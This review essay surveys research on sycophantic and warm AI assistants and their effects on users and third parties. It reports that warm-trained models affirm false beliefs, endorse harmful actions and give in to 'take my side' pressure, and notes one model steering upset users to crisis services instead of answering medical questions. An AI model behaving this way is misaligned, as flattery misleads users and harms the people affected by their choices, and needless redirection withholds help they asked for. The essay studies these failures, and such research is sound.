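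This model has one user and no persona settings. But a company sets its assistant's reporting habits in training, and the same habits may serve everyone. It seems, then, that people who check only unwelcome answers could worsen the answers that more careful users get. Removing a persona would not fix this externality, because it would come from how people check. The model doesn't measure how much worse anyone's decisions would be. The user knows the company's reporting policy, so if she also knew she had the weaker assistant, she could work out its honest estimate from what it reported.

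### Fragmentation

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how Joshi's "filter bubble of one" could divide people who started out agreeing.

Suppose 100 people all think it 60% likely that a new diet works. Since nobody is certain, about 60 tell their assistants that it works and about 40 that it doesn't. Each assistant replies with evidence one would expect if its user were right, and the users mistake this for ordinary evidence. After enough of these exchanges, about 60 people are nearly certain that the diet works and about 40 that it doesn't.

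The users have learned nothing about the diet. Their average belief is still 60%, as Batista and Griffiths prove it must be, so a survey that reported only the average would find no change. Yet the group began with one moderate opinion and has split into two camps, one of which is confidently wrong. This is the clearest formal support for the fear of fragmentation, but it assumes that users don't know the assistant is biased and that the assistant fits all its evidence to their views. The model also leaves out other sources of evidence, such as a doctor or a friend who tried the diet and gained weight.

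In Bos and Bosi's model (*AI Contagion in Social Networks*, 2026), errors from AI spread through people's conversations and posts, and developers then train later versions of the AI partly on what people have written. Ann can therefore pick up an error from Ben's assistant and help pass it on to future users. This makes her fully a third party, unlike anyone in the models above.

Without any regulatory filter on AI content, the model's equations imply that errors shrink if the following quantity is below 1 and grow if it is above 1: (share of information people get from each other × amplification of errors by repetition + share they get from AI) × fraction of error that survives checking and forgetting. For example, suppose people get a quarter of their information from AI and remove a fifth of the error in each round. If repetition multiplies errors by 1.3, the result is 0.98 and errors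 slowly disappear. If it multiplies them by 1.4, the result is 1.04 and errors keep growing.

A small change in how people share things can therefore matter a lot. Bos and Bosi also find that errors last longer when people talk mostly to others like themselves. But in their model the AI is equally inaccurate for everybody, with no slant towards individual users. They also measure how far each person is from the truth but not in which direction, so the model can't distinguish a society split into hostile camps from one in which everyone makes the same mistake.

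### Homogenization

The heating-bill example can also illustrate the opposite worry, that a shared assistant will make everyone think alike. Suppose the bill won't change, but the assistant's forecast is too high by 1. If Ann and Ben correct fully for the slant, Ben ends at 1 and Ann at 0. They are closer together than before, but the average of their guesses, which used to be exactly right, is now too high by 0.5. If they set money aside jointly, they will set aside too much. People who rely on one source share its errors, so their beliefs can converge without becoming more accurate.

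*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a large population in which each person starts with one piece of private information. Each person then repeatedly averages other people's opinions with the output of an AI trained on everyone's opinions. Everyone eventually agrees, and the paper examines how far their consensus is from the simple average of what they originally knew.

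Suppose 80 people in a majority group start with an average estimate of 10, and 20 people in a minority group start with an average of 20. Pooling everyone's information equally gives 12. If the majority's views carry 90% of the weight, perhaps because its members write more of the text the AI learns from, the consensus is 11. Everyone then agrees on an estimate that is too low by 1, and without disagreement they have little to alert them to the error.

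Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too quickly, almost no way of weighting people's views reliably improves learning compared with having no AI, because the AI keeps learning from opinions it has already shaped. Several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, reliably improve learning. Replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

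This doesn't support personal assistants, because a local system in this model draws on the people who know most about a topic, while an agreeable assistant draws on what its user already thinks. The model also can't test whether personal assistants would fragment shared beliefs, because its assumptions ensure that everyone ends up agreeing.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for personalized assistants. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, she writes, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. She calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement" because users with unusual tastes gain and other users lose nothing. This argument is convincing for caveats but much less so for a persona that backs its user in a quarrel, because it considers only users,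 and the other party to the quarrel may well lose. She acknowledges that filter bubbles and manipulation are real dangers, and would allow personalization only within universal safety limits.

The same AI product could both divide people's beliefs and make them more alike, though people often treat these as opposite worries. Cheng and Reshidi open with two people asking an assistant about intermittent fasting. One hopes it works and is told the evidence is encouraging. The other suspects it is a fad and is told the case looks weak. A third person who asked without revealing an opinion might get the same answer as millions of others. Beliefs could therefore diverge on questions where users reveal what they want to hear and converge on the rest.

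The two dangers call for different limits. Requiring every persona to report the evidence against the user's view would counter fragmentation. Requiring every persona to reach the same conclusion would too, but it would also spread any error in that conclusion to everyone.

### Relying on AI without being flattered

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how assistants could damage shared knowledge by giving very good advice, even if they flatter no one.

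In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as one's symptoms. People who make an effort to learn about their own case also add a little to what everyone knows. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. She gets almost no benefit from posting it, so she doesn't consider that benefit when deciding how hard to work. If an AI solves the bug for her, she makes less effort, and later programmers, whom she will never meet, find less to learn from. Their loss is an externality in the strict sense.

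The harm to general knowledge depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4%, better AI lowers the stock of general knowledge but doesn't make it collapse. If people respond more strongly, general knowledge can collapse to nothing once it falls below a critical level, and a sufficiently accurate AI makes collapse certain. Under a mild further condition, long-run welfare can rise at first as AI becomes more accurate, but eventually falls. Better ways of sharing what people have learned always help.

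The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, uses it to propose a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The model seems too simple to support such a drastic policy. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone in a generation as identical and has no overlap between generations, so no older person is around to teach a younger one. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow as partial evidence for the mechanism, but stresses that collapse is not guaranteed. The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption, some knowledge remains even in the worst outcome.

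This model does not include personas, and it gives no reason to think that a warm assistant does more harm than a cold one. But it does suggest a benefit that arguments about flattery overlook. The coach that Anderson and colleagues propose makes its user do some of the thinking, and that effort might help strangers as well as the user, but only if the results reach them, as when a programmer posts a solution online. Ben's calculations for his candle business would help nobody else unless he published them.

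## Tests of whether a warmer persona also changes what the assistant says

The formal models don't show whether a warmer persona changes an assistant's answers as well as its tone. If warmth and truthfulness can be separated, a developer can let users choose any level of warmth and set fixed limits on falsehood and unearned agreement instead. If they can't, a user who chooses a warmer persona also gets more errors, and may pass them on to people who never chose that setting.

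### Five models retrained for warmth

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models from 2024: Mistral Small, Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama. They told GPT-4o to make 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations warmer while keeping the meaning and facts the same, then trained each model on the results. They asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The medical questions came from exams, but the researchers reworded them so that the user asks about someone else, such as a fifteen-year-old brother, and a wrong answer could hurt that person rather than the user.

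The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase overall was 7.4 points. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. An original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he did escape.

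Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse here. An error rate that rises from 10% to 15% has risen by 5 percentage points, or 50%. The rise reported in the paper's abstract is 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the four averages above and presumably describes particular models or conditions. In a summary for their institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". If a model had been right 80% of the time, a 30% drop would reduce its accuracy to 56%, while a 30-point drop would reduce it to 50%.

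In some versions of the questions, the user also mentioned their mood or suggested a wrong answer, such as that London is the capital of France.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the assistant, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

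The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. But in the same analysis, their error rate was already 6.8 points higher when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so only about 4 of the 11 points look like extra agreement, and the rest look like general error. Ibrahim and colleagues also report early evidence that warm models affirm users too readily when they ask for personal advice. Such requests are closer to the case of the man who calls his brother a thief, but the study's main results concern questions with a right answer.

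### Was it the warmth or the retraining?

Retraining can damage a model whatever the style of the new replies. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold versions made between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer than the originals. The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as before, and only the smallest did noticeably worse on a test of general knowledge. The warm versions also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in errors between them and the originals by less than half a point.

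Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the earlier study left out an important comparison with a model retrained on the same kind of conversations without a change in tone. They made this comparison using three small models and almost ten times as many conversations. On the trivia, misconception and medical tests that both studies used, training on the unaltered replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, while training on warm replies lowered them by 5.9. They concluded that the lower scores come mainly from the mismatch between long, chatty conversations and short test questions.

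Both teams could be right. Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the Nature study ran its cold controls only on its three larger models. Small models may get worse after almost any retraining of this kind, while the larger ones got clearly worse only when the new replies were warm. Retraining a large model on unaltered replies would help settle this, but neither team did so.

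Shi and colleagues' own results also don't fully rule out harm from warmth. In a second experiment, they trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Warm training changed scores on the same three tests by no more than 3 points. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives at other times, the warm versions lost 23, 9 and 13 points. Three other versions were each trained to be warm about emotional problems, firm when a user was wrong and direct about mathematics. All did better on that test than the versions that were warm about everything.

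Sad, angry, happy or desperate wording in users' messages slightly reduced sycophancy on average, but it lowered accuracy on medical reasoning in five of the six models tested. The original Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed upset users to crisis services instead of answering the question.

### Asking for warmth in an instruction

Setting warmth to More in ChatGPT doesn't retrain the model. Seven styles and four scales of three steps each make 567 combinations, so OpenAI probably adds instructions to one shared model instead of training a model for each. The retraining results therefore matter more for the default persona, which a developer can train into a model for everyone, than for a user's own setting.

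When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm, they found a similar but smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy. When the user stated a false belief, the loss still reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

The effect also depends on the model and the task. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini increasingly warm instructions, its score on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. A general instruction to be warm raised a small Llama model's score on the same test from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed wording also helped the model reason. But the same instruction lowered its score on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about feelings and direct about facts prevented nearly all of its loss in mathematics.

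These models are old or small by late 2026. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 conversations with a simulated user who keeps pressing for the answer he wants. Another model scored sycophancy separately from coldness, so an assistant lost no marks for sympathizing. The scoring also covers unfairness to people outside the conversation. In one example, a team lead is sure that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant may acknowledge the lead's frustration, but it fails if it agrees without evidence or drafts a demand for the colleague's dismissal.

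With an ordinary prompt, the models failed in 26% to 64% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy. The most common failure, in about a third of them, was giving in to pressure without new evidence, such as "I need you to take my side". Conversations about family and friends produced the most failures, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so tests that stop at one answer would miss most of them. These figures don't show how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured versions that one of the models had already failed.

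Two stricter prompts reduced sycophancy in Gemini and GPT-6 Astra. The first told the models to put accuracy first and keep a neutral tone. Gemini's rate of sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but it neglected or misrepresented what users had shared in 41.8% of the conversations that tested for this coldness, up from 5.5%. The second prompt kept the rules about standing firm but asked for warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. With this prompt, Gemini was sycophantic in 24.9% of conversations and almost never cold. GPT-6 Astra was sycophantic in 27.4% of conversations with the ordinary prompt, 3.1% with the neutral one and 8.2% with the warm one.

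A warm assistant can therefore be much less sycophantic than today's ordinary ones, an encouraging result for those who want users to choose how warm it is. But warmth may still increase sycophancy, since all four models that received both strict prompts were 5 to 18 points more sycophantic with the warm one. The two prompts also differ in other ways, though, and Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the warm one to do well on their own scoring rules.

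### What the assistant knows about its user

A model may begin to mirror its user's views over long conversations, even if the user never changes a setting, according to MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026). Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested a simpler kind of personalization. They gave nine models a short profile of an invented user, with details such as age, education and personality, and compared each reply with one written without the profile. Another model judged which reply in each pair was more validating, more hedged or more accepting of the user's view. A result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

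Profiles made replies more emotionally accommodating. When users asked for advice or a moral judgement, the judge found the personalized reply more validating in about 65% of pairs and more hedged in about 69%, though a few models showed no clear change. Whether profiles made models more independent depended on the model's role. When giving personal advice, models with a profile were more likely to challenge the user's account of the problem, and the personalized reply was the more accepting one in only 27% of pairs. In debates, where a model first argued for a position and the user then agreed or disagreed, the personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs.

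The moral judgements are the most relevant to third parties. Kelley and Riedl took 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, all with a top comment that blamed the poster. Profiles made the replies kinder but did not change who they held responsible (a result of 50.3%). If an assistant knew the age and temperament of the man with the brother, it might comfort him more but probably would not blame his brother more. But the test compared replies only with each other, so they could all have been too easy on the poster.

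In ten-round debates, a profile alone did not make the model significantly more likely to abandon its position. The model abandoned its position more often when its opponent, played by another model, also cited supposed personal experience in every rebuttal. The profiles were random and were not persona settings, and a real assistant's memory may work differently. But in the shorter debates, models yielded more to users whose profiles suggested they wanted validation, the kind of preference an assistant could remember from past chats.

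### Do chatbots favour fringe views?

*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 article in the Financial Times, used tens of thousands of survey answers about politics and society to study popular chatbots. On average, the chatbots nudged hardliners on both sides towards the middle, even when the chatbot had information about their politics. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism.

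James Rosen-Birch objected in UnHerd (2026) that the users in these conversations were AI models, and that Burn-Murdoch had assumed how far their opinions would move. Burn-Murdoch gave the user's original opinion 80% of the weight and the chatbot's answer 20%, so a user at 10 on a ten-point scale who consults a chatbot at 6 always moves to 9.2, regardless of how a real person would respond. This is a serious objection to any claim about changing minds, but it largely doesn't affect the evidence about the chatbots' own answers. Rosen-Birch also accused the analysis of ignoring sycophancy, which seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch did check what happened when chatbots knew their users' leanings.

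However, he compared different products, not different personas of the same product. Information that a user is conservative does not instruct a chatbot to take the user's side, and the warm models in the Nature study did become more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

### Which traits matter

Agreeableness has the most direct evidence against it, though even that evidence is mixed. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and respond to thousands of opinions. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more, but in the largest model they agreed less.

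Playing any character also made those nine models less agreeable, on average, than they were as ordinary assistants. On a scale where 1 means agreeing every time, one Llama model scored 0.36 as an ordinary assistant and an average of 0.05 in character. Shah and colleagues counted all agreement as sycophancy, even when the opinion deserved agreement. Their measure of an agreeable character also combined sympathy and trust with avoiding conflict, so it can't show which of these made the difference.

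There is less evidence about ready-made modes. Common Sense Media's "unacceptable" verdict on Grok covered the default mode as well as Conspiracy Mode, so it doesn't show how much the conspiracy setting adds. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) had a better-suited design, testing Grok in November 2024 on nine conspiracy theories with and without its "Fun Mode". It also put the same questions to five other chatbots, and mainly found that safeguards varied widely between chatbots and between theories. The Fun Mode button disappeared a month after the tests, but users could still turn the mode on by typing a request.

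None of these studies tested ChatGPT's presets or its warmth scale, or whether sarcasm, enthusiasm or emoji make an assistant less accurate. The results for cold-trained models suggest that bluntness and brevity don't reduce accuracy, so a developer would have little evidence for restricting the Efficient or Cynical presets on that basis. The case for limiting how an assistant responds to "take my side" is stronger, because that instruction directly asks it to agree under pressure, which current models already do too often.

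## Experiments on how agreeable assistants change people

An agreeable assistant affects third parties only if its user thinks or acts differently as a result, so testing the assistant's replies alone can't show whether it affects them. In several large experiments since 2025, researchers have randomly assigned people more or less agreeable assistants and measured what they believed, intended or chose afterwards. The results seem to conflict. Agreeable assistants made people surer that they were right about their quarrels and their politics, but brought people with opposite inclinations closer together on a wide range of economic decisions.

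### How often models endorse what users do

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed things their users had done or planned to do. The test messages were 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

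The best-known result, that the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a gap of 48 points. The gap was 51 points on the Reddit posts, and Stanford University (2026) explains that the 49-point figure covers both sets. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user, which would put the models at only 58% on the requests for advice. Individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate, according to The Decoder.

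Humans endorsed none of the Reddit posters because Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the forum had voted against the poster. They also left out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. For a typical model, that left fewer than 900 replies to the 3,027 requests for advice, so the 87% describes only replies that were clearly for or against the action. Even so, the models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, which is hard to excuse as politeness.

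### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, in which readers had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an assistant that either treated their behaviour as justified or disapproved of it. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologizing.

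| Experiment | Change in sense of being right | Change in willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied (804 people) | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, supposed author of reply varied (801 people) | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real dispute (800 people) | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The changes are differences between people who got the endorsing reply and people who got the critical one. They were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use. There, willingness to make amends averaged about 4.4 among people who talked to the agreeable assistant and about 4.9 among those who talked to the critical one. Perhaps people are harder to sway about a quarrel they remember than about one they have just read about.

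In the first experiment, some replies had a warm, human-like tone and others a neutral, machine-like one. Tone did not significantly affect either rating. This is fairly good evidence that friendly wording does not, by itself, make people less willing to apologize. But the researchers kept tone and agreement separate, whereas the warmth-training study found that making a model warmer can also make it agree more. They also tested only a single reply, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of months with a friendly companion.

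These experiments are the closest anyone has come to measuring harm to third parties, because the ratings concern a particular person who did not choose the assistant and may be waiting for an apology. Participants also wrote letters to that person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after the critical replies and 50% of those written after the endorsing replies. This may be partly because the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

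Even so, the researchers measured intentions and did not find out whether anyone in the live chats later apologized, or ask the other people how they were treated. Reddit's readers had at least blamed the poster in the imagined disputes, but nobody checked who was at fault in the real ones. If the user had done nothing wrong, no apology was due, and an assistant that said so was not being sycophantic. Even if the other person deserved an apology, not getting one would often not count as harm on Feinberg's definition.

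### Agreeable compared with what?

Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral assistant in these experiments because they found that people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. They also had no group that consulted nobody, so the 0.49-point difference in the live chats is hard to interpret. If people who consulted nobody would have averaged 4.9, the agreeable assistant caused the whole difference by making people less willing to apologize, whereas an average of 4.4 would mean that the critical assistant caused it by making them more willing.

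A limit on flattery makes sense if flattery makes people behave worse than the default persona does. But the agreeable assistant in the live chats endorsed users about as often as leading products did at the time, so it resembled a default more than an assistant told to "take my side". The critical assistant was closer to a strong version of ChatGPT's Candid preset. On this reading, the experiment mainly supports making defaults less agreeable or encouraging people to use candid personas. It doesn't show how much more harm users cause when they ask for more agreement than the default gives.

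In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral comparison, with a second model removing validating language from the neutral assistant's replies before participants saw them. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else is different from feeling that you were in the right. It does suggest that part of the effect they found may have come from the critical assistant.

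### Three weeks with an agreeable assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. Over three weeks, participants had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or had none. All three assistants used GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, so the trial tested the effect of agreement rather than warmth. Many topics involved doubtful decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because unearned agreement would matter most in those cases.

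By the end of the experiment, people with the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with other people. They also became almost as inclined to take personal problems to their assistant as to friends and family. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them, and feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

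These findings suggest that a persona could also affect third parties without causing any quarrels, by making the user's friends seem a little disappointing beside an assistant that always understands him. The drop of 0.19 points is small, however, and Ibrahim and colleagues had classed the measure as exploratory before the trial began. They did not ask the friends whether they had noticed anything. The trial can't show whether the drop would grow over a year or fade as the novelty wore off.

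### Warnings

In the formal models of slanted advice, users who know about a slant can partly correct for it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. As in the earlier live chats, everyone talked with a sycophantic assistant about a real conflict. One group saw no label above the chat, a second saw a statement that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth group saw the same warning and also read that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

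Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about agreement reduced people's trust in the assistant and how objective they thought it was by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). But people felt just as well understood, and the warnings did not significantly change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

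The title slightly overstates the findings, though. With either warning, the results are compatible with a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's sense of being right. The researchers had decided beforehand that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so the experiment didn't rule out a useful effect on that measure. It did rule out a useful effect of the strongest warning on making amends, where the largest plausible improvement was 0.09.

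A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a label to protect the user's brother or partner. The implications are less clear for someone who types "take my side". He knows what he asked for, while participants in the experiment read only that the assistant "may" agree with them, and each could have assumed the warning was about other people.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate one group's views on gun control and to question another group's, and gave it no special instructions for a third. A control group chatted about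 owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the control group's and 4.04 points more certain, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme and reduced certainty. The standard chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, though the researchers had expected it to. An ordinary assistant may therefore do little to harden political opinions, at least over one short conversation, but instructing it to validate the user does have an effect.

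The third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. Some chatbots supported or challenged participants with facts, and others did so without any. Participants' attitudes became more extreme with the supportive chatbot than with the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. These results give some experimental support to the worry, based on Chandra and colleagues' model, that a chatbot could mislead its user by choosing which true facts to mention. They also suggest that an assistant could be supportive about politics without making users' views more extreme, as long as it included the evidence on the other side.

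Holding a stronger opinion about gun control does not in itself harm anyone. The effect matters to third parties if many users become harder to reason with or a few do something dangerous, and an experiment with one short conversation cannot detect either. Sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic with neutral assistants and found no significant effect of that kind after three weeks.

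### Thirty decisions and a group with no assistant

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether ordinary AI advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. In March 2026, they recruited about 1,500 Americans and gave each person ten decision problems from a set of 30. The problems included investing money, estimating a tax bill, supporting an economic policy and sharing money with a stranger. They took all 30 from earlier research so that they could not pick problems likely to give a particular answer.

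For each problem, participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately, talked for a few minutes to an assistant designed to behave like ChatGPT, or talked to a more sycophantic version that the researchers had told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The ordinary version was already sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

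People who leaned in opposite directions made decisions that differed by about 1.03 standard deviations when they consulted no assistant. Talking to the ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 problems, though the evidence for any single problem was often weak. Only one problem, which asked people how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak evidence of a wider gap. People who talked to the ordinary assistant also made smaller errors on questions with a correct answer.

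With the more sycophantic assistant, most of the convergence disappeared, but people didn't end up further apart than with no assistant. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no assistant, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the results. Most of them, 82.3%, expected the assistant to push people apart, and only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. Economists and computer scientists were wrong at similar rates, as were senior and junior researchers. The order of the questions probably encouraged this mistake a little, because the researchers predicted whether the assistant would be sycophantic just before they predicted its effect on people's choices. Their errors are still a good reason to distrust confident predictions about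 personas when those predictions are based only on how the assistant talks.

#### What convergence means for other people

In some of the 30 problems, participants' choices affected someone else's earnings. In one, people had $3 and decided how much to send to a stranger, who would usually receive double that amount. In others, they chose whether to contribute to a common fund or to cooperate with a partner. Actual choices with other people's money at stake are better evidence of conduct than a stated intention to apologize.

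But a smaller gap isn't necessarily good for the recipients. Suppose one participant leans towards sending a stranger $2.50 and another leans towards sending $0.50. Advice that moves them to $2.30 and $0.70 narrows the gap without changing the total the strangers receive, while advice that moves them to $1.50 and $0.50 narrows it much more but leaves the strangers with $1 less. Across all 30 problems, the ordinary assistant moved the two sides by similar amounts in opposite directions (0.11 down and 0.10 up), but those averages don't show whether strangers received more or less money.

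### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each experiment compared.

| Topic | Assistant | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A real quarrel | Told to endorse the user | Critical assistant | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
| Political issues | Told to validate the user | Chat about pets | More extreme and more certain |
| Political issues | Standard | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
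| Thirty decisions | Similar to ChatGPT | No assistant | Opposed people closer together |
| Thirty decisions | Told to build confidence | No assistant | No significant change in the gap |
| Thirty decisions | Told to build confidence | Assistant similar to ChatGPT | Less convergence |

On all three topics, people who got a more agreeable assistant ended up favouring their own side more than people who got a less agreeable one. When researchers compared a standard assistant with no assistant, or with small talk about pets, it did not make people's views more extreme. These findings are compatible because the size of the effect depends on the comparison. In the political experiments, people who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up with attitudes about 2.7 points more extreme than the control group's, but about 5 points more extreme than those of people who used the disagreeable chatbot. A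 study without a control group would have reported only the larger difference.

The choice of comparison can't fully explain why the results differ. Chatbots instructed to agree made political attitudes more extreme than small talk did, while the more sycophantic assistant in the 30 decisions did not widen the gap at all. One possible reason is that nearly a quarter of the considerations it raised were opposing ones. The outcomes also differ, because expressing a stronger opinion about abortion has no effect on pay, whereas many of the 30 decisions affected participants' pay.

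The topic probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann think advice brought people closer together because it contained information, and people did converge more when the assistant stated more facts. An assistant has a lot of information about tax and investment, but all it has about a user's brother is what the user has typed. It can suggest how the brother might see things, but it has no independent account of what he did, so the encouraging result for the 30 decisions may not apply to family quarrels.

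Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral problems, which counts against the idea that sycophancy is especially damaging whenever morality is involved. But their moral problems mostly concerned strangers and small sums of money, and did not require anyone to admit, for example, to having treated a sister badly. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that agreement may do more harm where people's identity is at stake, such as in politics and personal conflict.

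The experiments' findings on tone are consistent. Friendly wording did not change people's willingness to make amends, and validation without facts did not make political views more extreme. In the 30 decisions, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor than flattery of how far people moved. A limit meant to protect other people should therefore focus on what an assistant endorses and omits. There is much less reason to restrict how warm or enthusiastic it sounds.

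### What users want

If people strongly want flattery, limits on it will deprive them of something they value, and companies will be tempted to supply it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones, trusted their source more, and were about 13% more willing to consult it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair", although it had merely taken their side. Rathje and colleagues found that people chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones and thought only the disagreeable ones were biased.

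Ibrahim and colleagues offered 500 people a more balanced choice. Each person had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. The other 45.4% chose an assistant that did not take their side, so demand for candour is larger than the popularity of flattery might suggest. Many people might use the coaching mode that Anderson and colleagues propose, though most might leave it off.

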